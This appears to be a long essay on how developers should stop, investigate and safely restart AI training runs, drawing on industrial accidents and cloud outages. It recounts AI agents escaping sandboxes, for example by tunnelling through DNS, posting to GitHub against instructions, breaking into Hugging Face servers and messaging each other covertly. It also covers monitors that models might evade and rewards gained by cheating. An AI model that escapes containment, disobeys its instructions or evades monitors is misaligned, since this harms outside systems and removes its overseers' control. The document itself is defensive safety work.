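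Software can stop a run within seconds at any hour, whereas a person might hesitate for fear of harming their career. But software detects only what its designers built it to detect. People are better at dismissing false alarms because they can ask a colleague whether strange traffic is a planned test. They are also better at spotting trouble that no one has defined, as the team at OpenAI did in May.

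Engineers reduce false trips by requiring alarms from more than one sensor. Suppose each of three monitors gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases and misses 10% of dangerous ones. If a trip requires alarms from two of the three, false trips fall to 0.03% and misses to 2.8%. Those figures assume that the monitors fail independently. Three monitors that all read the same chain of thought may fail together, so at least one should measure something else, such as network traffic.

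Trips only protect people while they are switched on, and people may switch them off if they are dangerous or annoying. On Piper Alpha, the crew had switched the automatic fire pumps to manual, as they routinely did when divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not suck a diver into the intake. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them. The crew had a good reason to disable the automatic start but no safe substitute for it. If engineers disable a trip on a cluster for a test, the runbook should require another safeguard in the meantime, and the trip should switch back on automatically after a set time.

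OpenAI says its "end goal" is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. In September, it told two members of Congress that it was building this capability, but people still made shutdown decisions at the time (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Control Room can now take a stop order directly from a monitoring system, though OpenAI has not published which alerts trigger such an order.

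OpenAI's incident report also describes an intermediate design, in which software ends an evaluation if the people it has paged do not respond within a short time. Anyone who responds can still use their judgement, and the software acts only if nobody does. This would not help if a tired engineer acknowledged the page and then did nothing, so the software should also act if the 30 minutes run out without a recorded decision.

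The break-even formula suggests full automation where great and irreversible harm could occur within minutes, as when a model is already inside someone else's system. The run should then stop automatically, and people should investigate afterwards. If the behaviour is ambiguous but contained, a person with a deadline will usually decide better. US reactor standards require a protective action, once started, to run to completion, and allow only a deliberate act by an operator to reset it. A training cluster needs the same rule in either case, to keep restart software from treating a protective stop as a crash and resuming the run.

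### Confirming that everything has stopped

OpenAI's own record shows that a model can remain in use after an order to shut it down. By July 23, four days after the alert, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the family of research models behind most of the break-in. On July 29, OpenAI found another checkpoint from that family still in use, with little traffic, and shut it down.

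The first report may have been honest and careful. A team can only switch off the copies it knows about. A large research organisation may have copies of a model in evaluations, side experiments and other models' training, and copies with little traffic are the easiest to overlook.

The runbook can set out much of the procedure for confirming that a model has stopped. It can require a current list of everywhere each model runs, and require a second person to check the stop against readings that do not come from the scheduler, such as power use or network traffic. It can also forbid anyone to report that a model has stopped until both are done. Searching for copies missing from the list takes judgement, because the searcher has to think about who might have wanted to use the model and where they would have put it.

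### Preserving the evidence

Repairs can destroy the evidence that investigators need. In early July, before OpenAI understood what its agents had been doing, its security team rebuilt the software service the agents had been using to exchange messages. The rebuild closed some security holes but also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and within days the agents found another way to communicate.

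Later that month, responders found files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They preserved the files before removing them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which helped connect OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. If the responders had deleted the files without preserving them, making that connection might have taken longer.

Preserving evidence sometimes conflicts with stopping quickly. Cutting the power wipes the machine's memory, which may hold the only record of what a process was doing. Freezing the process keeps that record but takes longer and might fail. Responders should stop the harm first, even if they lose some of the record. After that, a mandatory rule can forbid anyone to delete, rebuild or reuse an affected system until someone has copied it. The investigators can decide what to copy first and when they have copied enough.

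Some repairs cannot wait until responders have copied the evidence. If an agent has stolen a password, responders should revoke it immediately, which destroys little evidence. Good preparation removes much of the remaining conflict between acting quickly and preserving evidence. If the cluster continuously sends its logs to storage that neither the model nor the job can alter, the most important evidence is already safe when somebody cuts the power.

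The scheduler can also destroy evidence by assigning the stopped job's machines to the next job in the queue, which overwrites their memory and local disks. After a safety stop, those machines should therefore stay out of the pool until the investigators release them.

### Where the computing power goes

Machines released by a stopped run will soon be used for other work. On August 7, after early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the GPU allocation of Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the RL workloads it analysed, while that of other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

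Those figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as many GPUs as Astra, and that total use fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the small drop as a measure of how little a safety restriction achieves, even at a company that wants it to work. That seems too harsh a judgement of the restriction itself, because OpenAI was worried about what Astra in particular could do, and work on Astra did fall sharply.

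The shift also makes stops cheaper. If the team in the earlier example moved 85% of the idle chips to equally valuable work, a needless stop would cost $36,000 instead of $240,000, and the threshold would fall from about 0.5% to 0.07%. A team is unlikely to find other work for thousands of chips within six hours, though, so the saving applies mainly to stops that last for days.

Moving the work to another model is dangerous if the fault lies in the environment, because a second model in the same leaky sandboxes could escape by the same route. The stop order should therefore name what has to stop, whether that is one model, everything that uses a particular sandbox service, or all work with tools. A developer that wants to slow its research overall has to limit the total computing power in use, because stopping one model will mostly speed up the others.

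## Giving permission to restart

Once everything has stopped, the pressure shifts to restarting, because the harm appears to be over and idle chips cost money every hour. The people who know the run best are usually also the most eager to restart it, and managers will often ask them whether it is safe.

Permission to restart needs stricter rules than an order to stop, because a mistaken restart puts the model back in the conditions that caused the problem. It should also require stronger evidence than permission to start a run that has never misbehaved. Until investigators know the cause, the model may pass every test only because the tests missed the problem.

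A simple comparison shows how long it is worth investigating. Let W be the cost of keeping the run idle for another day and H the harm if it restarts with the fault still present. Let d be the amount by which another day's work would lower the probability of that harm. Waiting pays if

d > W / H

At $2.50 an hour each, 16,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day. If H is $50 million, another day is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by about 2 percentage points. If the team has moved 85% of the chips to equally useful work, 0.3 points is enough. Nobody can measure d precisely, but the formula is a reason not to set a restart date before the investigation has produced any results. It doesn't justify leaving a run idle after the investigators have run out of useful tests.

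### Salem and the post-trip review

In February 1983, operators restarted Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey without noticing that its automatic shutdown system had failed. The system relied on two circuit breakers. Opening either one would cut the power that held up the control rods, which would then drop into the core and stop the reaction.

On February 22, the water level in a steam generator fell too low during a start-up, and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment, so the crew assumed that the automatic system had worked.

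The plant's computer had recorded the order of events, but nobody studied the printout closely enough to see the failure, and the plant restarted. On February 25, the water level fell too low again, and again neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. It was running at low power and suffered no damage. Investigators discovered the first failure only when they went back to the earlier printout.

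In both breakers, the part that responded to the automatic signal was sticking after poor maintenance, so neither breaker could back up the other when that signal came. The manual command also worked through a second mechanism, which was sound.

The NRC responded in July 1983 with Generic Letter 83-28. Among other things, reactor owners had to describe how they would review every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. Their descriptions had to cover:

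- the criteria for an acceptable restart
- the reviewers' authority, qualifications and training
- the records that reviewers would use to reconstruct the event
- the method for comparing what happened with what should have happened, including whether safety equipment worked
- the criteria for seeking an independent assessment, and guidelines for preserving evidence

Comparing actual with expected behaviour would have exposed the fault at Salem. The reactor did shut down on February 22, so reviewers also needed to check which signal had opened the breakers.

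When a plant could not positively identify the cause of a shutdown, the NRC did not forbid a restart but suggested that the plant consult a competent group, such as its operations review committee, before anyone authorised one. The same approach seems right for a training cluster. A total ban could keep a run idle for months over a fault that nobody can reproduce, but the engineers who failed to explain the fault shouldn't decide on their own that it doesn't matter.

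When a cluster has eight fault stops a day, operators cannot meet after each one. Software can do the basic checks, such as which command ended the job, whether every process stopped in the expected time, and whether any safety alert is still open. If any check fails, the software should hold the restart and call a person.

OpenAI's restart in July 2026 closely resembles Salem's. Heavy agent activity had brought down a software service, and the security team rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing. According to the timeline OpenAI later published, the service was back on July 8, and agents regained internet access through it the same day. Three days later, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

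The repairs fixed only the faults the responders knew about. A post-trip review would also have covered why the service was receiving so much traffic, which might have led the responders to the agents.

### Two start-ups that should have waited

Chemical companies use pre-startup safety reviews to check that equipment works, procedures are ready and staff are trained. US law requires these reviews for new plants and significant modifications. The US Chemical Safety Board has investigated two fatal start-ups in which the review was missing or inadequate.

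On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a 170-foot tower, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that contractors had been using for work on another unit.

BP's rules required a pre-startup review, but the coordinator responsible did not know they applied, so nobody carried one out. The review should have caught the faulty level instruments and cleared nonessential people from the area. Technicians had begun to check the instruments and alarms, but a supervisor told them the unit was starting and there was no time to finish. The startup procedure nevertheless had a supervisor's initials beside those checks.

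On August 28, 2008, Bayer CropScience was restarting a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after replacing its control system and a waste-treatment vessel. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel with solvent and heat it before adding methomyl, a pesticide that can decompose violently. An interlock blocked the methomyl until the solvent was hot enough. Because the heater had trouble reaching that temperature, operators were used to bypassing the interlock, and they did so again. Methomyl built up in the vessel and set off a runaway reaction. The vessel burst and killed two workers. It was close to a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

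Bayer's pre-startup review was inadequate. The company was under pressure to resume production, and staff started the unit before they had finished checking the equipment or learned the new control system properly. A solvent-only trial run with every interlock switched on should have shown that the heater was too weak for the written procedure.

Initials on a form are poor evidence that a cluster is ready, so the runbook should require the output of each test, with the time and the software version. The tests should run with every safeguard on. Before the restart, operators should also cut off any outside system that the resumed run does not need, to limit the harm if something goes wrong.

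### A hold that recovery software cannot clear

The rule for restarting machinery after an emergency stop would also suit a training cluster. Under the international standard ISO 13850 and European machinery law, resetting an emergency stop may only permit a restart, not cause one. After a worker releases the red button, somebody has to give a separate command to start. The worker at the button may not be able to see a colleague reaching into the other end of the machine, so the separate command gives people another chance to look.

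To protect people who repair machines, US lockout rules require each worker to put a personal lock on the switch or valve that isolates the machine from its energy supply, and to remove that lock themselves. When several people work on the same machine, it cannot start until all of them have removed their locks. An employer may remove the lock of an absent worker, but not the lock of a worker who is present and disagrees with restarting. The employer must first verify that the worker is not on site and make reasonable efforts to contact them, and must make sure they know about the removal before they resume work.

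Before every launch, the scheduler should check for a hold on the training run and refuse to start the job if it finds one or cannot get an answer. Recovery software should be able to read the hold but not change it. After a hold is cleared, the job should stay stopped until a person separately orders it to start. The security, safety and infrastructure teams should each be able to place their own hold, and clearing one should leave the others in force.

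A safety hold should apply to the model, its checkpoints and the suspect environment, wherever anyone tries to run them, because holding a single job may not be enough. In Slurm, an administrator can hold a queued job so that its owner cannot release it, but the owner may be able to resubmit the same work under a new job number.

Unlike a padlock, which protects the worker who carries its key, a hold on a training run mostly protects strangers. Its owner faces no physical danger from releasing it and may be under pressure from colleagues to do so. The owner may also go on holiday or leave the company during a long investigation. Each hold should therefore belong to a role outside the run's team, with a named deputy. If the owner refuses to release the hold, a manager who wants to restart the run should not be able to bypass them by treating them as absent.

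### How the 2026 pauses ended

#### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In mid-2026 OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long tasks because the model had got around its sandbox restrictions. In one case it spent an hour finding a way to post results on GitHub, although its instructions allowed it to post only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

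Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also replayed a small set of past failures with new safeguards in place, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

Replaying past failures is a good restart test because it checks the new safeguards against the behaviour that led to the pause. But a model does not repeat itself exactly, so a replay may go well by luck. One miss that OpenAI called minor was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on one machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The possible damage was limited, so "minor" may be fair, but reviewers should still judge a miss by what the action could have done, to avoid repeating the mistake made at Salem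 on February 22.

Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a share r of episodes, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests to show with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than one episode in 1,000. A model just under that rate would still misbehave in nearly 100 episodes of a 100,000-episode run, so testing cannot replace containment.

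#### The large run restarted on August 28

After its broad halt in July, OpenAI decided workload by workload what could resume. In August, it described requirements that included stronger isolation for code written by models, and networks in which compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back the largest planned run for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the large run had restarted on August 28, after the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

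This sensibly combines rules and judgement, because every workload had to meet a common standard but engineers examined each one individually. The published standard is vague in places. OpenAI required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" but did not say how much would be enough. It reported that in tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI did not give the number of tests, and the run that restarted was for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently.

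#### The September pause

OpenAI halted frontier training again after an agent reached the internet from a run that was supposed to be offline. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's incident report. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, could still reach the outside world, and it used DNS to send questions to a public chatbot.

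NDTV dates the start of the pause to September 2, while Business Standard gives September 20. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The correct date is therefore September 20, and NDTV probably dropped a zero.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But, as at Salem, the automatic stop failed, which left staff confused about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

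OpenAI decided that before ending the pause it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI could have met the red-teaming condition however badly the tests went, because the condition required only that the tests be run. The testing agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This conclusion still allows for difficult routes, and for easy ones that the monitors would detect. A stricter condition would require another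 round of attacks after the last repair, in which no agent escapes.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company moved this training into an offline environment. The move may matter more than any single repair because it removes many possible routes at once.

#### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a new classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment. Anthropic modified the classifier for training so that the model would not learn to evade it.

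By then, most RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for a newer version of the classifier. Releasing environments separately let safer work continue and reduced the pressure to approve the difficult cases.

Anthropic had used a similar process in April, when it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that models could earn by cheating. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another run. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

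Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as these incidents showed. It has added tests for such behaviour, including a security task with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to identify reliably. A restart that relies mainly on tests is therefore less safe than one that also assumes the model may misbehave.

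#### Who decided, and who checked

| Restart | Main published conditions | Named approver | Outside check before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, by July 20 | New safeguards tested on past failures | None | None reported |
| OpenAI's large RL run, August 28 | New security and safety requirements in place | None | Of the July incident, but no reported check of the new safeguards |
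| OpenAI's frontier training, October 1 | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | None in press reports | None reported |
| Anthropic's RL environments, by August 31 | New classifier, with manual review for some | None | None reported, though a review by METR was planned |

Outsiders did more to explain what had gone wrong than to approve the restarts. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the July incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times.

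It is also unclear how far OpenAI's board was involved. In July, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, which does not mean the committee approved them. In August it promised clearer rules about who may approve a restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. An engineer could not tell from that wording whose refusal would keep a run stopped.

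### Safety cases for training

On September 28, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more formal way to grant permission. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier RL run. Control Room now also requires a safety case for each job. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. Britain began to require them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster.

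A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run cannot harm anyone outside the company". The team writing it divides the claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states its assumptions. A checklist can show that a firewall is on, but in a safety case the team also has to explain why the firewall would be enough if the model tried to get past it.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include using checkpoints from a training run to attack that run's sandboxes, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to RL training.

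Under OpenAI's proposed principles for frontier AI training safety, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language report, lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

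The September incident provides evidence for and against this approach. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the assumption about internet access was false, and writing the argument down had not prevented that mistake.

Once engineers know that an assumption is false, they can withdraw permission from every run that relies on it, and OpenAI eventually extended the pause to its other most capable models. The runbook should make this automatic, so that when an assumption in a safety case fails, every run that depends on it stops until somebody has repaired the argument.

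The more serious danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the task as paperwork.

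As with monitors, several vetoes reduce this danger only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If three independent reviewers each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time, all three will miss it in only 2.7% of cases, but if they rely on the same summary from the run's team, the figure could be close to 30%. At least one reviewer should therefore examine the raw evidence and try to prove the case wrong. That reviewer should work outside research, since at least two of the three managers on the list presumably work in it.

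### A model list of restart conditions

The list below is for a safety stop of an RL run with tools. It combines the NRC's post-trip review with conditions from the 2026 restarts. Each signatory is responsible for something their own team can check. Job titles will differ between companies.

| Condition | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| The stop worked as designed, or engineers have explained and repaired what failed | A record of which command ended each process, and when | Head of infrastructure |
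| Investigators have copied what they need | An inventory of logs, files and checkpoints in protected storage | Lead investigator |
| Investigators know the cause, or an independent group accepts a restart without knowing it | A timeline that explains every alert, or the group's written reasons | Lead investigator, or the chair of the group |
| At least two independent barriers block the route the model used | Failed attempts to repeat the incident against each barrier alone | Head of security |
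| No other active run has the same fault | A check of every run that uses the same service or relies on the same assumption | Head of infrastructure |
| Monitoring and the automatic stop work | A replay of the incident that raises an alert and stops a test job in time | Head of monitoring |
| The model, its tasks and its rewards are fit for further training | Tests based on the incident, with the number of trials and a pass mark set beforehand | Head of alignment |
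| The safety case is sound as a whole | The evidence above and a list of remaining doubts | Heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |

The run's own team knows the system best, so it should collect much of the evidence and request the release, but it should not sign for any condition. The head of research still has an interest in restarting, but can only veto a restart, not overrule anyone else's veto.

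Every condition is mandatory, but most leave room for judgement. The head of security decides whether two barriers are independent, which is what mattered at Salem. The head of alignment decides which behaviour to test. Rules can't settle these decisions in advance, but they can require a named person to make them and record the reasons.

If investigators cannot find the cause, the independent group should ask whether the barriers would hold whatever the cause was. It could then approve a narrower restart, for example with no outside connections and fewer tools. If a broken disk caused the doubtful alert that began the stop, the lead investigator can show this, and the other signatories will have little to do. They should still confirm that the stop worked, since the failure at Salem was discovered only because the shutdown system had to act again.

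A small company may not have eight people to fill these roles. In that case, one person can sign for several conditions if they do not work on the run, and an outside engineer can be the independent reviewer. If the company can't find anyone independent to sign, it should keep the run on hold or restart it without tools.

Each signature should apply to a particular checkpoint, software version and network configuration, and should expire after a few days. If engineers change any of these before the restart, the signatories whose evidence is affected have to review the system again, so that the company doesn't start a different system from the one they approved.

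## Bringing the cluster back in order

Once the signatories have approved a restart, engineers have to get the approved system running. The power stays on after most safety stops, so the early steps are only checks. If the machines were also powered off, engineers have to restart every layer, and most layers depend on the ones below them.

Cloud companies have published accounts of restarts like this after outages. Most of their machines serve customers rather than train models, but they use similar schedulers, storage and networks. Fixing the original fault often took less time than restoring normal service. In October 2025, a central database at Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost its network address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS restored the address information after 2 hours 37 minutes, but customers could not start new virtual machines normally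 for another 11 hours 25 minutes.

### Power and cooling

Power and cooling have to come back before the chips, because nothing runs without power and the chips overheat without cooling. The runbook still has to specify how reliable the supply must be before engineers put load on it.

In October 2026 a cable fault cut the only active power feed to a Google data centre in Britain. Google (2026) reports that the backup generators did not start because their controller was measuring voltage on a second feed, which was live but disconnected from the building. The batteries ran out within minutes. Staff switched to a standby supply, and the machine rooms had power again 80 minutes after losing it. Google waited almost three and a half hours more before letting customers' traffic return, while it confirmed that backup power worked and repaired its storage. A second cut during those repairs could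 have made the damage worse, so a tested backup supply should be a mandatory condition for restart.

Machines should also restart in groups. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site where a main switchboard can carry 120% of its rated load for about 45 seconds before it trips. On 13% of the switchboards, the planned spare capacity was under 50 kilowatts, roughly what one rack of 36 GPUs draws. The facility's staff know which switchboards are nearly full, so they can choose the order in which the groups restart.

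In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all of the data centres of Facebook, now Meta, from one another, and power use at individual sites fell by tens of megawatts. Facebook (2021) explains that suddenly reversing such a dip could have endangered everything from electrical systems to caches (fast temporary storage), so engineers raised the load gradually, as they had practised in drills. Because nothing broke, it is unknown how much faster they could safely have gone.

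### Power swings and the grid

A training job can disturb the grid even when its average demand is steady. In synchronous training, all the GPUs calculate at once and then wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for rack power supplies, reports that an H100 GPU's power drops by 80% almost instantly during the wait. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that power also dips when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint to finish.

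In a large job these dips add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Their frequency also matters, because parts of a power system can resonate, much as a child's swing goes higher when each push is well timed. Long transmission lines can resonate at less than one cycle per second, neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5, and turbine shafts at 7 or more. The power fluctuations measured in the paper were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

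In January 2019, an unstable power plant in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only when the plant went out of service. Its power output swung by about 200 megawatts, less than the largest training jobs might cause. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, and the paper reports no case of a training job damaging a turbine.

Engineers have three main ways to smooth the swings:

- Software can run dummy calculations while the GPUs would otherwise wait. Meta's version slows training by less than 3%.
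- The GPU can limit how fast its power rises and falls, and hold a minimum level. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, this used 10.5% more energy.
- Batteries or capacitors in the rack can absorb the swings with little waste, but storing enough energy to cover a whole start-up or shutdown would be expensive.

Choukse and colleagues recommend using the GPU settings for the start and stop of a job and the storage for the swings in between.

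Power smoothing is easy to lose in a restart. Meta's engineers turn theirs on with a single software setting. If somebody relaunches the job from a fresh configuration without it, the job will train normally but send its full power swings to the grid, so checking the setting should be mandatory. The GPU's smoothing feature also keeps the chip drawing its minimum power for a programmed delay after the work ends, so anyone using power readings to confirm a stop has to wait until that delay has passed.

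#### Reconnecting

Data centres can also disconnect from the grid at the same time. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, and automatic attempts to re-energise the line repeated the voltage dip. Many data centres had protection that counted the dips and moved the site to backup power after the third. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in the NERC slides *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

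Many sites could not switch back to grid power automatically, so staff had to do it by hand, and the load stayed off the grid for hours, as Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports. Meanwhile, the grid had more generation than it needed, which raises frequency and voltage. A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power after one line fault. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has experienced. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

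A sudden return of load also strains the grid. NVIDIA estimates that generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand. Even an engineer who knows the site well cannot see whether neighbouring sites are about to reconnect too, so a large restart should not be left to local judgement. It should require the grid operator or utility to agree on the time and rate.

The rules for bringing a cluster back are patchy. In March 2025, Bauer still listed as open questions whether large loads should have to register with NERC and whether NERC's standards needed requirements for connecting them. A Texas law passed that year requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency, but it does not specify how fast the load may return. After the 2026 event, PJM said that data centres should not have disconnected over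 a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally.

Each utility can set its own limits on how many megawatts a site adds or drops per second, how far its demand fluctuates, and how strong the swings are at dangerous frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job allowed to fluctuate by only 10 megawatts. The GPU feature alone could not meet that limit, because at least 20% of each chip's rated power can still vary. The runbook should give the site's limits as times an operator can use. At a limit of 10 megawatts per minute, for example, bringing up 150 megawatts would take at least 15 minutes.

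### Network and identity services

Almost every later step needs the network, because machines have to find each other and staff have to log in. If either fails, engineers may know what is wrong but be unable to fix it.

On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring service at OpenAI made every machine in each cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software that manages the cluster. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the new service, and it was too overloaded for them to access. They shrank the clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface and added servers, in parallel. The first cluster recovered after 80 minutes and the last after more than four hours.

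In 2021, Facebook's engineers lost both their normal and backup remote access. They had to travel to the data centres, which are deliberately hard to enter, and work on equipment that is deliberately hard to modify. Facebook still considered the everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

After the 2024 outage, OpenAI promised "break-glass" access, an emergency way into the control plane that works in any circumstances. A training cluster needs this too, but an account with that much power could also clear a safety hold or reconnect the sandboxes to the internet. The emergency account should be able to stop jobs and repair services, and the hold should be kept in a separate system with its own keys.

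Engineers should bring up the management network and the emergency account first and test both before starting anything that could overload them. They should restore the sandboxes' outside connections last, if at all. This order should be mandatory, because a network engineer who restores "the usual configuration" in good faith may reopen the route the model used.

### The scheduler and its backlog

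Releasing a hold could cause a failure much like OpenAI's outage on March 4, 2026. A software safeguard called a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on an increasingly outdated picture of the system. OpenAI later explained that when the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took many inference servers out of service together. Engineers reassigned the capacity by hand, and the disruption lasted about half an hour.

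A safety hold can last for weeks, and the job queue keeps growing during that time. Some jobs that were legitimate when they were queued may no longer be, such as successors to the stopped run, evaluations of a model that nobody should be using, and jobs configured for the old sandbox settings.

The AWS outage began with a similar mistake on a smaller scale. A program checked that its list of network addresses was newer than the one in use, then was delayed. By the time it applied the list, the check was out of date, and the program overwrote a newer list. A clean-up program then deleted the old list, which was now in use, and left the database with no address. Software should therefore check that an action is still valid immediately before carrying it out.

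The scheduler should start with job launching switched off. Engineers should archive the old queue as evidence, empty it, and let owners resubmit what they still need. Owners of harmless jobs will find this annoying, so software could resubmit unrelated work in small batches after checking it against the current settings. Clearing every job connected with the held model should still be mandatory, because nobody can reliably review thousands of old jobs under pressure to restart.

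Google's recovery in October 2026 also shows why job launching should be off by default. Its cluster managers began rescheduling jobs five minutes before the network devices were back online and ten minutes before repairs to damaged storage began. That may have been harmless for customers' jobs, but after a safety stop, rescheduling that early could start agents before any monitoring was running.

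### Storage and overload

Jobs cannot load a checkpoint until storage works, and storage may need repairs after a sudden loss of power. In one case at Google, repairs went on for more than two hours before traffic could return. Responders kept some services off to avoid making the recovery harder. A runbook could not have specified the right waiting time, but it can require proof that the data are intact and leave the timing to the people watching the repairs.

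The next danger is that restarting tasks all request their data at the same moment. In June 2025, a faulty policy update crashed the software that authorises requests to Google Cloud. Google had a switch ready to disable the faulty part, and engineers finished using it everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some of the larger regions, the restarting tasks all queried the same database and overloaded it. Recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, according to Google's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

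The software lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each task waits a random time before retrying and the maximum wait doubles after every failure. If 10,000 tasks retry every second, the database gets 10,000 requests a second. After six doublings, the same tasks spread their retries over 64 seconds, an average of about 156 requests a second.

AWS had a harder version of this problem. The system that manages its physical servers had to renew contact with each one, but there were so many that the first attempts timed out before it could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. They tried several remedies for almost two hours, then limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. The system regained contact with every server 74 minutes later.

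The arithmetic of a backlog shows why limiting the work helped. If B tasks are waiting, the system completes m tasks a minute and n new ones arrive each minute, clearing the backlog takes

B / (m − n)

minutes. With 60,000 tasks waiting, 1,000 completed and 900 arriving, that is 600 minutes. Cutting arrivals to 500 reduces it to 120. If n is larger than m, the backlog never clears, however long the operators wait.

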